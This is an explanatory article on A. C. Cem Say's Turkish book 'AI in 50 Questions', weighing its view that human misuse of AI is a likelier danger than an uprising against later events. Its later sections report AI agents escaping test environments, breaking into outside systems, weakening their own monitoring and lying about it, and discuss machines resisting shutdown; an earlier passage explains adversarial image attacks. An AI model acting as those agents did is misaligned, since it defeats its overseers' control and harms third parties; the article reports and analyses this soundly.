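# A. C. Cem Say's "50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ" (AI in 50 Questions): its claims and its reception

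## The book, its author and its account of thinking machines

*50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* ("Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions") is a Turkish popular-science book about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. Its author, A. C. Cem Say, is a professor of computer engineering at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. The book came out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Other writers mostly report what it says about the history of AI and the abilities of machines. Under Question 44, Say judges that people using AI to oppress other people is a more realistic danger than AI rising up. Ulusaler (2019) read this passage out when introducing him at a talk.

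The book belongs to *50 Soruda* ("In 50 Questions"), a series in which each volume answers fifty questions on one subject. A Turkish government library's catalogue entry, *50 soruda yapay zeka* (2019), lists it as volume 17 of the series and number 59 on the book list of *Bilim ve Gelecek* ("Science and Future"), a popular-science magazine. It has 184 pages, so answers average less than four pages each. That is enough for a claim and an example but hardly for a long derivation, and it suits a reader who wants to look up a single question. Very little of the text is online. Its contents are known there mainly through Turkish writers who cite the book, and they report Say's conclusions more often than his arguments.

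Say is a theorist by training and interest. His Boğaziçi University staff page, *A. C. Cem Say*, lists his research interests as theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot compute), quantum computing, AI and natural language understanding. He was writing about machine minds long before the book. His "Akla Doğru" ("Towards Reason") appeared in the journal *Cogito* in 1998, and İşgüzar draws on it repeatedly in *Çelik İrade* ("Steel Will"), an essay of about 2021 on trust in AI. Say also often speaks in public. According to Boğaziçi University, he gave the first of its "Open Lectures". He also shared the platform with Tanol Türkoğlu at a Bahçeşehir University event (Boğaziçi University, *Is Artificial Intelligence Our Master or Slave?*). In September 2022 he discussed AI on Habertürk television with two other computer scientists, Şeyda Ertekin and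 Deniz Yuret (Yuret, 2022, *Teke Tek Bilim Programı*).

*50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* was Say's first popular-science book. His next, *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* ("New World, New Net"), appeared in May 2020 and covers a much wider range of subjects. According to Boğaziçi University's *New World, New Net*, Say begins with physics and the discovery that information is a measurable quantity, tells the lives of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and then covers the internet, cryptocurrencies, AI in medicine and the dream of escaping death by downloading the mind to a computer. He ends by arguing for optimism. He also wrote a textbook, *Yapay Zekâya Giriş* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence"), with Bahadır Yıldız and Sedat Yalçın, teachers at Hisar Schools, for anyone with a high-school education. Boğaziçi University says its topics include machine learning, evolutionary programming and state space search,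 in which a program looks for a route from a starting position to a goal.

Reading the book's claims about machines as claims about danger requires three terms. Misuse means people using AI to harm others. Loss of control means an AI system itself doing harm by acting against the intentions of the people in charge of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent disaster for humanity. Misuse and loss of control differ in who causes the harm, while "existential" describes its scale, so a case of misuse can be trivial or catastrophic.

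### A centuries-old goal

Say's department describes the subject of the 2018 book as the centuries-old goal of building a "thinking machine" and scientists' work towards it since the invention of the computer. Similarly, a footnote in Yeşilkaya's *Felsefi Bir Sorun Olarak Yapay Zekâ* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Philosophical Problem", 2022) lists the book first among three works on whether anyone can build a thinking machine with human-level intelligence and abilities. None of the Turkish papers that cite the book on this subject repeats a definition of AI from it. Yeşilkaya uses one from the American computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues, who described AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

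"Thinking machine" means more than a machine that behaves intelligently. On some views, a machine could behave intelligently without thinking, and a good part of the philosophy of AI is about whether the two really differ.

Say gives Turing the central place in the history of AI. In a tax journal article, *Felsefe Perspektifinden Yapay Zekâ, İnsan, Sanal Gerçeklik ve Gelecek* ("AI, Human, Virtual Reality and Future from Philosophy Perspective"), the science-fiction writer Acar (2019) cites page 28 of the book for Turing's standing as the father of computer science and the founder of AI. İşgüzar cites the book and a university magazine for the account that a group under McCarthy first used the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a text asking the Rockefeller Foundation to support a study of whether people could build intelligent machines. The group met at Dartmouth College the next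 year. Many histories start the field at Dartmouth, but calling Turing its founder places its start in 1950, when he asked in the philosophy journal *Mind* whether machines can think.

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in separate rooms and has to work out from their answers which is which. A machine then takes over one of the two parts. If the interrogator is wrong about as often as before, the machine passes, and Turing thought little then depended on whether we say it "thinks". Acar points out that much still depends on what the word means. If thinking means reasoning, or drawing conclusions from premises, then machines already think, but a philosopher who means something else by it can accept every result and still deny that they do.

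It is harder to tell how far back Say's "centuries" go. Acar's history starts with Aristotle, who imagined tools that do their work unasked, decided that such tools were impossible and concluded that free people needed slaves. Yeşilkaya begins with Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is a kind of calculation, and gives most space to René Descartes. Descartes thought that two signs would always reveal a machine. It could utter words, even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever a person said to it. And however well it did some things, it would fail at others, because reason serves in every situation while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each task. It is uncertain whether Say discusses these philosophers too, though the book is evidently broad. In *Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions*, a reader's account from 2023, Şen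 describes a history of computer science "from A to Z" that includes the lives of scientists, and reports gaining a new respect for philosophy, logic and mathematics.

### Can robots fall in love?

Say answers on page 159 that they can. Acar reports this in an endnote but leaves out the reasons. If the answers are roughly equal in length, that page is close to Question 44, so Say probably discusses robots in love and AI as an instrument of oppression within a few pages of each other.

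Part of a reason appears in İşgüzar's essay, which cites the book alongside Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* for the view that feelings and desires may be nothing more than biochemical interactions. If so, a person in love is in a certain physical state with physical causes, and whether a robot could be in love depends on what makes that state love. If it is the particular chemistry, a robot of metal and silicon cannot be in love, however it behaves. If it is the pattern (what the state responds to, and what it makes the person notice, remember and do), another material could carry the same pattern, and a robot in that condition would be in love in the same sense as a person.

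Say seems to favour the pattern. His department's summary of *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* includes the thesis that nobody can understand "understanding" without viewing humans as information-processing entities. Something is an information processor because of what it does with information, whatever it is made of. Together, the two books yield an argument for the answer on page 159, but it combines a premise from 2018 with one from 2020, and Say may argue quite differently on the page itself. The 2018 premise is also cautious, since İşgüzar writes that feelings "may" be biochemical and credits the thought to Harari and Say jointly.

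Say knew the opposing case well, since he had discussed it in "Akla Doğru" twenty years earlier. İşgüzar cites the essay for the view, held by the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, that living brains have something no machine can imitate. In his best-known argument, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back fluent replies, but the man understands none of it. Since a computer only follows rules of this sort, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Much the same argument applies to love, since a robot could follow the rules for lovesick behaviour and feel nothing. Defenders of thinking machines usually reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system.

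Acar accepts Say's answer and asks whether machines that can love, be afraid and show courage can also be anxious. Acar thinks this looks possible, because engineers are simulating the modern human being. But in the same article Acar also questions what experience of a self, if any, is behind the "I" when the humanoid robot Sophia produces the sentence "I am Sophia", and that doubt applies to love as well.

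The answer about love dates from 2018. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him. The conversation settles very little, because a program that has learned from human writing can be expected to produce declarations of love whether or not it feels anything, as in the case Searle's argument describes.

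### A few Nobel prizes away

Say seems to have thought that human-level machine intelligence was possible in principle but still a long way off. İşgüzar contrasts his estimate with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that the crawling machines of his day would surpass human beings in the twenty-first century. For some researchers, İşgüzar writes, that is still "a few Nobel prizes" away, citing Say's book and *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The phrase implies that faster computers alone would not be enough, and that progress also depends on scientific discoveries whose timing can't be predicted.

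İşgüzar's list of what was missing includes a full account of how the brain works, more powerful computers and networks, and a way to give robots feelings or common sense. İşgüzar cites Bostrom and an essay Say wrote in 1998, so the list shows what Say thought two decades before the book and perhaps still thought when he wrote it.

The essay is clearest on common sense. Say explains that in AI this is a technical term for the knowledge of the world that everyone shares, whether or not they have been to school. An encyclopedia entry, for example, makes sense only to a reader who already knows many things that the writer left out because everyone knows them. Those omitted things are common sense. People can understand one another in few words because they share most of this knowledge, and they misunderstand one another, even in the same language, when their knowledge differs.

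If common sense is what people do not bother to write down, a machine that learns from writing will have trouble acquiring it. İşgüzar cites another author's example, in which a program that learns from an article about the arrest of Martin Luther King Jr. may associate Black Americans with something negative, because it has the words "black" and "arrested" but not readers' knowledge of the civil rights movement.

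Say expressed the more confident side of his view in broadcasts the year before the book. In August 2017 he gave a twelve-minute interview to SBS Turkish, a service of the Australian broadcaster SBS. In *Artificial Intelligence with Prof. Cem Say*, Ozuner (2017) summarises the interview as saying that machines can be more intelligent than humans. That could mean that machines already surpass people at particular tasks, or that they will one day do so across the board. Both readings are consistent with human-level machines being several great discoveries away. On the Turkish radio programme *Açık Bilinç* the same year, his examples were all narrow systems, each good for one kind of task: AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go; a pair of Facebook programs that bargained with each other; and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. İşgüzar recounts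 that Tay turned racist and abusive after less than a day of conversation with people on Twitter.

Of the book's known statements about machines, its estimate of how far they had to go has held up least well. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense after all, from enough text, and their builders made them without a full theory of the brain. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Forecasters still disagree about how long the remaining progress will take. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. For "Experts and Superforecasters Update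 Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a broader milestone, AI that outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer was 2050, assuming that it comes this century.

### The car that missed the pedestrians

Say did not think the machines of 2018 saw the world as people do. İşgüzar cites the book for a case in which someone slightly altered a driverless car's camera input, in ways a human eye could not detect. The car's system then failed to register the pedestrians in front of it and treated the road as clear.

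İşgüzar does not report Say's explanation, if Say gives one. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a standard explanation in 2014. In the simplest case, a program scores an image for "pedestrian" by multiplying the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adding up the results: *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. An attacker shifts the brightness of every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever lowers the score. The score drops by ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|). Each shift is too small to see, but the drop adds up over all the pixels, and a camera image can have millions of them. The neural networks that recognise images are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but over very small changes they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

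The case is evidence that a program can label images as accurately as a person without relying on the same features. İşgüzar concludes that such fragility casts doubt on whatever the network has learned, and notes that developers may prefer simpler, more easily explained methods, such as decision trees, where safety requires transparency, as in medical diagnosis. Simplicity does not protect a model from the attack, though, since the weighted sum above is about as simple as a model can be and fails in the same way.

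Driverless cars have improved considerably since 2018. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (*Fortune*, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles were driven in ordinary traffic, where presumably nobody was tampering with the cameras. A network can interpret nearly every street correctly and still misread an image made to deceive it. Such an attack is a case of misuse even though the machine is what fails, because a person has to make the image.

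## The book's view that people using AI are the likelier danger

In Question 44, Say considers the misuse of AI on the scale of a whole society. Ulusaler (2019), in *Adil ve Demokratik Gelecek İçin Nasıl Bir Yapay Zekâ?* ("What Kind of AI for a Just and Democratic Future?"), quoted three sentences from the answer when opening a talk by Say. Say writes that some people worry that AI will one day rise up and crush human beings. He considers it a "more realistic" risk that people will use AI, by methods he discusses earlier in the answer, as an unprecedented tool for crushing other people. He adds that defending democracy and standing against exploitation will remain a duty in the technological future.

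The contrast is sharper in Turkish because Say uses one verb for both dangers, *ezmek*, which means both "to crush" and "to oppress", so they differ mainly in who does the crushing. His phrase for people crushing people, *insanın insanı ezmesi*, also sounds like the Turkish for the old socialist expression "the exploitation of man by man", and he mentions exploitation by name in the next sentence. He probably has economic as well as state power in mind.

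### The methods

Ulusaler's quotation starts after Say's description of the methods, and Ulusaler did not name them. Shortly before the quotation, Ulusaler listed automated censorship, real-time tracking, profiling, the monitoring of communications, state-backed fake news and China's "citizen score", and asked what would happen when algorithms with large records of people's behaviour could steer their choices. Any of these would fit Say's sentence, but Ulusaler raised them as questions for the talk and did not credit them to the book, so Say may have described other methods.

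If the methods are "unprecedented", they must do something that informers, police files and human censors could not. The obvious difference is cheap automation. A secret police force needs people to read letters and listen to calls, so its reach depends on how many it can hire and trust. Software can go through everyone's messages at once, and its owners don't have to rely on the loyalty of so many people. Say may explain the difference in another way. He has also publicly defended people who were falsely accused on the basis of forged digital evidence, so he had seen people use computers against others without AI.

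### How far Say argues for it

In these sentences, Say compares the dangers of an uprising and oppression, judges oppression more likely, and draws a political conclusion.

He introduces the judgement of likelihood with *bence*, "in my view". The methods are presumably his evidence that AI can be used for oppression. He gives no reason in the three sentences for thinking an uprising less likely, which he would also need to support the comparison.

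Say's estimate of how far off human-level machines were could also support his view that people using AI are the likelier danger. An uprising would require a machine whose aims conflict with people's and that is capable enough to achieve them, whereas oppression requires only a useful tool and people who want to dominate others, both of which existed in 2018. If human-level AI was still a few Nobel prizes away, oppression was clearly the nearer danger. However, this argument weakens as machines become more capable, and Say doesn't specify what period his ranking covers, writing only that some people fear an uprising "one day".

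Likelihood is also only part of what makes a danger pressing. People often compare risks by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do. Suppose that oppression is ten times as likely as an uprising. The uprising is still the larger risk if it would do more than ten times the harm, and human extinction might well be that much worse. A defender of Say's ranking can reply that oppression may be an existential risk too, since a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be a permanent disaster. That is a good reply, but it concerns the size of the harm, and Say compares the two dangers only by how realistic they are. A reader could accept his ranking and still want to put more effort into preventing an uprising.

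The book makes its case easier by comparing the danger from people using AI with a machine uprising that crushes humanity. An uprising is the most cinematic form of loss of control, but a system can do harm against its owners' intentions without rebelling. The two dangers can also occur together. A state that hands its policing to a system it does not understand is oppressing people with AI, and may also lose control of the system.

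Say states the political duty after ranking the two risks, but the Turkish has no "therefore", and he leaves the reader to connect them. He writes that it will *continue* to be a duty, which means it was one before AI and would remain one even if he had ranked the risks wrongly. AI makes neglecting the duty more harmful. It may also make the duty harder to perform, since close surveillance hinders organising an opposition. Ulusaler asked whether AI would weaken or strengthen democracy, and whether people or machines would be quicker to learn how to fight the new forms of control. If the machines are quicker, it matters a good deal that people act early.

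### Three professors on the Facebook programs

Before the book came out, Say had publicly ranked the dangers of AI somewhat differently. Boğaziçi University's *Future nightmare of humanity is not evil robots, it's unemployment* is an interview with Say and two of his then colleagues in the computer engineering department, Levent Akın and Ethem Alpaydın. It followed 2017 news reports that Facebook had "pulled the plug" on two AI programs after they invented their own language.

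Akın explained that Facebook's researchers wanted a program that could haggle with people. To speed up the learning, they had two programs haggle with each other in English and rewarded them for doing well. The reward did not depend on grammar, so the programs began to use words in ways no human would. In Say's similar account, the researchers noticed the drift, stopped the program and trained it again, this time rewarding proper English too. Alpaydın understood that the researchers had shut the programs down because of errors, and pointed out that the story had not appeared on the scientific mailing lists he followed. The three differ slightly on whether the researchers shut anything down, but none of them saw any danger in the episode.

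They were right about the incident, though it is a better example of loss of control than they allowed. The programs did what they were rewarded for, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. People who worry about loss of control often have this mechanism in mind, and it doesn't require a machine to resent anyone or want to rebel. The mistake at Facebook was easy to see and correct, but the worry is about systems whose builders notice a mistake too late or can no longer stop the system.

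Asked in the interview whether AI was dangerous, Say contrasted its possible economic effects, such as unemployment, with existential threats to humans, and called the risk of the latter "negligibly small in the near future". This is bolder than Question 44 in that he judges the risk itself, while "more realistic" only compares it with another. But it is also more cautious, because it covers only the near future. The danger he ranks higher is unemployment in the interview and oppression in the book.

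Unemployment is not clearly a case of either misuse or loss of control. An employer who replaces clerks with software usually means them no harm, and the software does what the employer wants. The mention of exploitation in Question 44 may link the two answers, if Say thought that the machines' owners would gain power over people who had lost their jobs, but he doesn't make that argument in either answer.

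### Where Akın and Alpaydın differ from him

The interview's headline fits Akın and Alpaydın better than Say, who mentions unemployment only as an example. Akın called widespread unemployment the worst case but said proper planning could prevent it. Alpaydın was gloomier, predicting that many professions would disappear, partly because of AI, and that the resulting unemployment might bring famine and mass migration. He suggested more lifelong education and thought Turkey should choose technology to suit its own labour market. He said robots that replace workers make sense in Japan, where birth rates are low, but he preferred tools that make workers better at their jobs for Turkey, where unemployment is high. For example, he thought simultaneous translation software for people who speak no foreign language would be more useful there than robot tourist guides.

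Akın also came closest to the view in Question 44, arguing that AI is no threat on its own and, like any other tool, becomes dangerous only when people use it with evil intentions. Say, however, calls misuse the more realistic danger rather than the only one, and he considers AI a tool without precedent. Akın's claim that AI is dangerous only through evil intentions is also hard to reconcile with his own worst case, mass unemployment, which could happen without them.

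Akın argued that robot overlords were impossible with the technology of the day because each AI system has one purpose, and a program built to play chess cannot diagnose patients. That was a fair description of the systems of 2017, but it is no longer true, because a single language model can attempt both tasks. Anyone who wants to defend the ranking today needs another reason.

The interviewer also brought up Elon Musk, who had called AI an existential risk, and Mark Zuckerberg, who disagreed. Akın suspected that they were talking about different things, and that Musk meant machines equal to humans. Alpaydın thought each spoke from his own company's point of view. Say concluded only that at least one of them was badly wrong about AI's potential.

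### Lifts, judges and hackers

If people are the main danger, it matters whom the law can hold to account. The interviewer asked whether the company, the programmer or the designer would be responsible when a robot injures someone. Say expected people to divide responsibility much as they do now after a lift accident. A lift moves without a driver, and its passengers have almost no control over it, yet nobody blames the lift. Investigators ask whether the manufacturer, the maintenance firm or the building's owner was at fault.

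The comparison works well for a machine that breaks down, but less well for one that has learned its behaviour from data. An inspector can usually trace a lift accident to a worn cable or a missed service. Every part of the car that failed to register pedestrians may have been working. The fault was in what the network had learned and in what an attacker did to its input. A court can still hold somebody responsible, but the investigation will be harder than Say suggests.

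His colleagues gave more specific answers. Alpaydın placed responsibility with the company that builds the system, as he said already happens with aircraft autopilots. Akın expected courts to decide case by case, sometimes against the company and sometimes the user. He mentioned RoboLaw, a European research project whose proposals went to the European Parliament as a guide for lawmakers. He also expected judges and lawyers to specialise in AI, and thought an "AI police" unlikely. Say could imagine AI systems working as judges or police officers, but asked whether such a system could decide if it was guilty of a crime. He did not think people were ready for that, at least in the short term.

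Say proposed making driverless cars more intelligent to counter hackers who might take them over. He added that a new official body might one day strictly regulate the software of crucial systems. Alpaydın considered hacking a security problem, not an AI problem, and noted that people use cars despite the risk of theft. Akın wanted safeguards that would keep a car from doing anything dangerous even if it were hacked.

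These measures protect a system from outsiders, but in Question 44 the danger may be the owner. A government that watches its citizens with AI doesn't need to hack anything, and an official body might answer to that same government. More intelligent software would make the surveillance more effective. Akın's other proposal, a higher-level ethical system inside an AI that would decide whether to act on what it receives, is more relevant to this problem. It could refuse requests from a user with bad intentions, but an oppressive owner could have it removed or order an AI without it. Perhaps that is why Say ends his answer in the book with democracy, which is a check on the owners themselves.

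Whether he discusses jobs or legal responsibility elsewhere in the book is uncertain. Şen mentions neither in a short account of it.

### "No use fearing the inevitable"

When the interviewer finally asked whether the three had anything to add, Say replied, "There is no use fearing the inevitable!" He did not explain what was inevitable. If he meant that AI is bound to do great harm, the remark contradicts Question 44, because nobody can have a duty to prevent what will happen anyway. If he meant AI itself, or machines more intelligent than people, which Ozuner reports him discussing that August, the two statements are compatible, because people will still decide what to do with the machines. The wording of Question 44 supports the second reading, since Say takes a "technological future" for granted and describes a duty that people will have in it.

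An interviewer suggested to Say that the Industrial Revolution would never have happened if scientists had foreseen the damage to the environment. Say disagreed, arguing that its advantages were innumerable. On this view, a technology is inevitable because people will keep choosing it even when they know the harm it does.

But people choose technologies one at a time. A country can use machine translation and refuse to build a citizen-score system, and refusing is one of the plainest ways to resist oppression by AI. Anyone who regards every use of AI as inevitable has given up that option. Say's interest in a regulator suggests that he did not hold that view, and his remark was in any case about fear, not action. Ulusaler ended the speech similarly, urging the audience to put fear aside and do its duty to defend democracy and freedom. Say gives no such advice in the three sentences from the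 book, and fear of oppression may be one reason people defend democracy.

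## How that view stands against events since 2018

Some people who build AI now worry about losing control of it at least as much as about its misuse. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to get one. His worry is about future systems, and he judges current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026).

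People who hold this view usually fear the mechanism behind the Facebook programs, but in a system that its builders can no longer correct. They argue that almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a capable system has a reason to resist correction even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. People have brought down oppressive governments before, but they could not recover from extinction.

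Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record of past cases, and other experts judge differently. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *Risk and Responsibility at the Frontier of AI*, a study of six interviews with the three, found both agreement and disagreement about the threats from AI. Hinton has also warned of extinction, while LeCun has long considered such fears exaggerated, so expertise in building these systems evidently does not settle the question.

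In Turkey, Çağrı Mert Bakırcı, founder of the popular-science site Evrim Ağacı ("Tree of Evolution"), accepts the part of the argument about capability. In an interview with Yaşar (2026), *Çağrı Mert Bakırcı ile söyleşi (2)*, he reasons that human intelligence came from physical and chemical processes, so he sees nothing to prevent a similar mind on silicon chips. Unless there is an obstacle that nobody has noticed, he expects AI to go far beyond human intelligence. He does not predict extinction, but says the important question would then be whether there was any need for humans. Yaşar's introduction also mentions that AI may concentrate power in a few organisations, which is closer to Say's concern. Bakırcı's site has published an article, *Yapay Zeka ve Felaket Riskleri* ("AI and Catastrophic Risks"), on scientists' call for governments to oversee AI safety.

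### How far ahead each side is looking

Part of the disagreement may be about timing. If the "near future" in Say's 2017 interview meant five years, he was right, and Hubinger, who considers even the 2026 models low-risk, could agree with him. Question 44 is harder to reconcile with Hubinger's view because it has no time limit.

Since 2018 there have been many cases of governments using AI against people, but no catastrophe caused by AI acting alone. This record is only weak support for Say. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly, and at that rate humanity would still have had a 92% chance of getting through eight years without such a catastrophe (0.99⁸). Both Say and Hubinger would therefore expect a record like this, and it is even weaker evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

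### A million calls an hour

The evidence for misuse is much more direct. One of the best-documented recent cases is that of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. In August 2025 Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the *Guardian* article "'A million calls an hour'" that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud servers since 2022. The title was the unit's own phrase for the scale it wanted. Intelligence agencies have usually had to choose whose calls to keep, but with room for some 200 million hours of audio, the unit could keep a large part of a population's calls and decide later whom to investigate. A separate system scanned text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rated each message's risk based on its wording.

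Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes and to find grounds for arresting people when the officers had no good reason to. The Israeli military said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that its purpose was to counter terrorism. Microsoft investigated, and in September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the use of AI services. Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some storage and AI services. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data by then.

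This is close to the danger in Question 44. But reporters could document the case only because insiders talked, so it can't show how common such systems are. It also doesn't show how much worse AI made things, since Israel's military rule in the West Bank is decades older than the software. The case does show that oppression with the help of AI is already happening, which matters when comparing its likelihood with that of a machine catastrophe, but it doesn't make such a catastrophe more or less likely.

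It also raises a difficulty for Say's remedy, which is for people to defend democracy. The Palestinians in these territories have no vote in Israeli elections, and democracy does not automatically protect people a state watches who cannot vote in it.

On 1 April 2026 the Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects, TMMOB (2026), raised related concerns about Turkey in its response to a report by the Turkish parliament's AI commission. It said the commission considered AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency, and did not fully assess the risks to labour, privacy, peace and public oversight. The union's Chamber of Computer Engineers and *Bilim ve Gelecek* had jointly organised the 2019 talk at which Ulusaler quoted Question 44. The response shows that Turkish engineers still have worries like Say's, but it discusses what could go wrong and adds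 no actual cases.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Whether loss of control is a serious possibility depends largely on whether AI remains a tool. Bakırcı allows that it may, if research hits a technical or regulatory barrier, and says AI will then be no more than an extremely advanced calculator. The events of 2026 suggest that "tool" is already a poor description of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer and choose the steps themselves.

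By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to *Fortune* (October 2026), in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...". The best known became public in July, when OpenAI said its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week later. PBS reported that models from both companies had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems without authorisation, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News (October 2026), in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", reported that OpenAI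 thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The companies themselves describe the July incidents less dramatically. They put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that had left a way onto the internet, and on tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents "cheated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. People were in a sense at fault, but for carelessness rather than oppression. These cases are loss of control rather than misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company, and standing up to exploitation would not have fixed a badly configured test.

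These cases are also far from an uprising. In the published accounts, the agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned work by means their operators would have forbidden. The cases confirm an important step in Hubinger's argument, that a capable system can treat a safeguard as another obstacle, but not the later step, that people can no longer stop it. OpenAI found out what its agents had done and could still shut them down.

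Nineteen cases are also very weak evidence of frequency, because calculating a rate requires the number of runs as well as failures. OpenAI itself decides what to disclose. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. OpenAI was then preparing a voluntary reporting scheme.

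A fall in reported cases could mean either that agents are behaving better or that their misbehaviour has become harder to find. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and their developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In tests of its Astra model, OpenAI found that this reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. The count of misuse has a similar problem because some surveillance is secret, so comparing the two totals would be a poor way to rank the dangers.

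### Mixed evidence on jobs

In the 2017 interview Say contrasted existential risk with unemployment, and the evidence on jobs since then is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", did not find that AI was displacing workers generally, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", similarly found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

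Canadian evidence is a reason for caution about blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (Head Topics, November 2026). A weak labour market hurts beginners first, with or without AI. Call centres are perhaps a clearer case. "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (Revelio Labs, October 2026) put the industry's employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Yet an industry association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to "AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?" (*The Straits Times*, November 2026).

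So Say was right to expect economic effects before an existential threat, although nothing measured so far resembles the mass unemployment that Akın and Alpaydın feared. The figures can't show that the existential threat is small, and in the long run severe job losses may even be evidence that it isn't. An employer can do without nearly all staff only if machines can do nearly everything the staff do, including planning and research, and Hubinger worries about machines with those abilities. If unemployment ever became as bad as Alpaydın imagined, Say's reason for calling existential risk negligible would probably no longer hold.

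### Where the two dangers meet

Question 44 treats oppression and an uprising as if concern about one were a reason to worry less about the other. The remedies for the two do sometimes conflict. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered two open letters in the summer of 2026, one on the importance of open-weight models and one calling for control over the pace of AI development. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which makes it harder for a government or a few companies to monopolise AI, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Controlling the pace of development requires an authority that can inspect computers and stop projects, and an oppressive government would want those powers.

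Obedience creates a similar conflict. If researchers made AI systems do exactly what their owners wanted, they would largely have solved loss of control, but they would also have given oppressors a subordinate that never leaks secrets or refuses orders. Someone who fears both dangers therefore has to ask whose intentions a system should follow, as well as whether it follows them.

In other respects, each danger makes the other worse. An agent that can break into a company's systems when nobody wants it to can probably do the same on a government's orders. Competition also connects them. Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. A government that wants AI for power over its rivals or its own citizens adds to the pressure to move quickly, which leaves developers less time to find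 out what their systems will do.

The order of Say's ranking therefore matters less for policy than it first appears. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents, which Johnston wants, would help investigators with both misuse and loss of control. The public oversight that the Turkish engineers found missing from their parliament's report would also help with both, provided the overseers were independent of the government.

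### Say's later position

It is uncertain whether Say still ranks the dangers as he did in 2018. His 2020 book, *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ*, ends with an argument for optimism, which is consistent with either ranking. He discussed AI again on the September 2022 Habertürk programme, but Yuret's post about the broadcast only names the participants and links to the recording. The programme aired about ten weeks before the release of ChatGPT and almost four years before the agents got out of their test environments.

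## Publication and reception in Turkey

The book was selling steadily well before ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject. The Istanbul publisher 7 Renk ("Seven Colours") published it in 2018, and the government library's catalogue entry, *50 soruda yapay zeka*, lists a ninth-printing copy dated 2019. The ISBN is 9786055888589.

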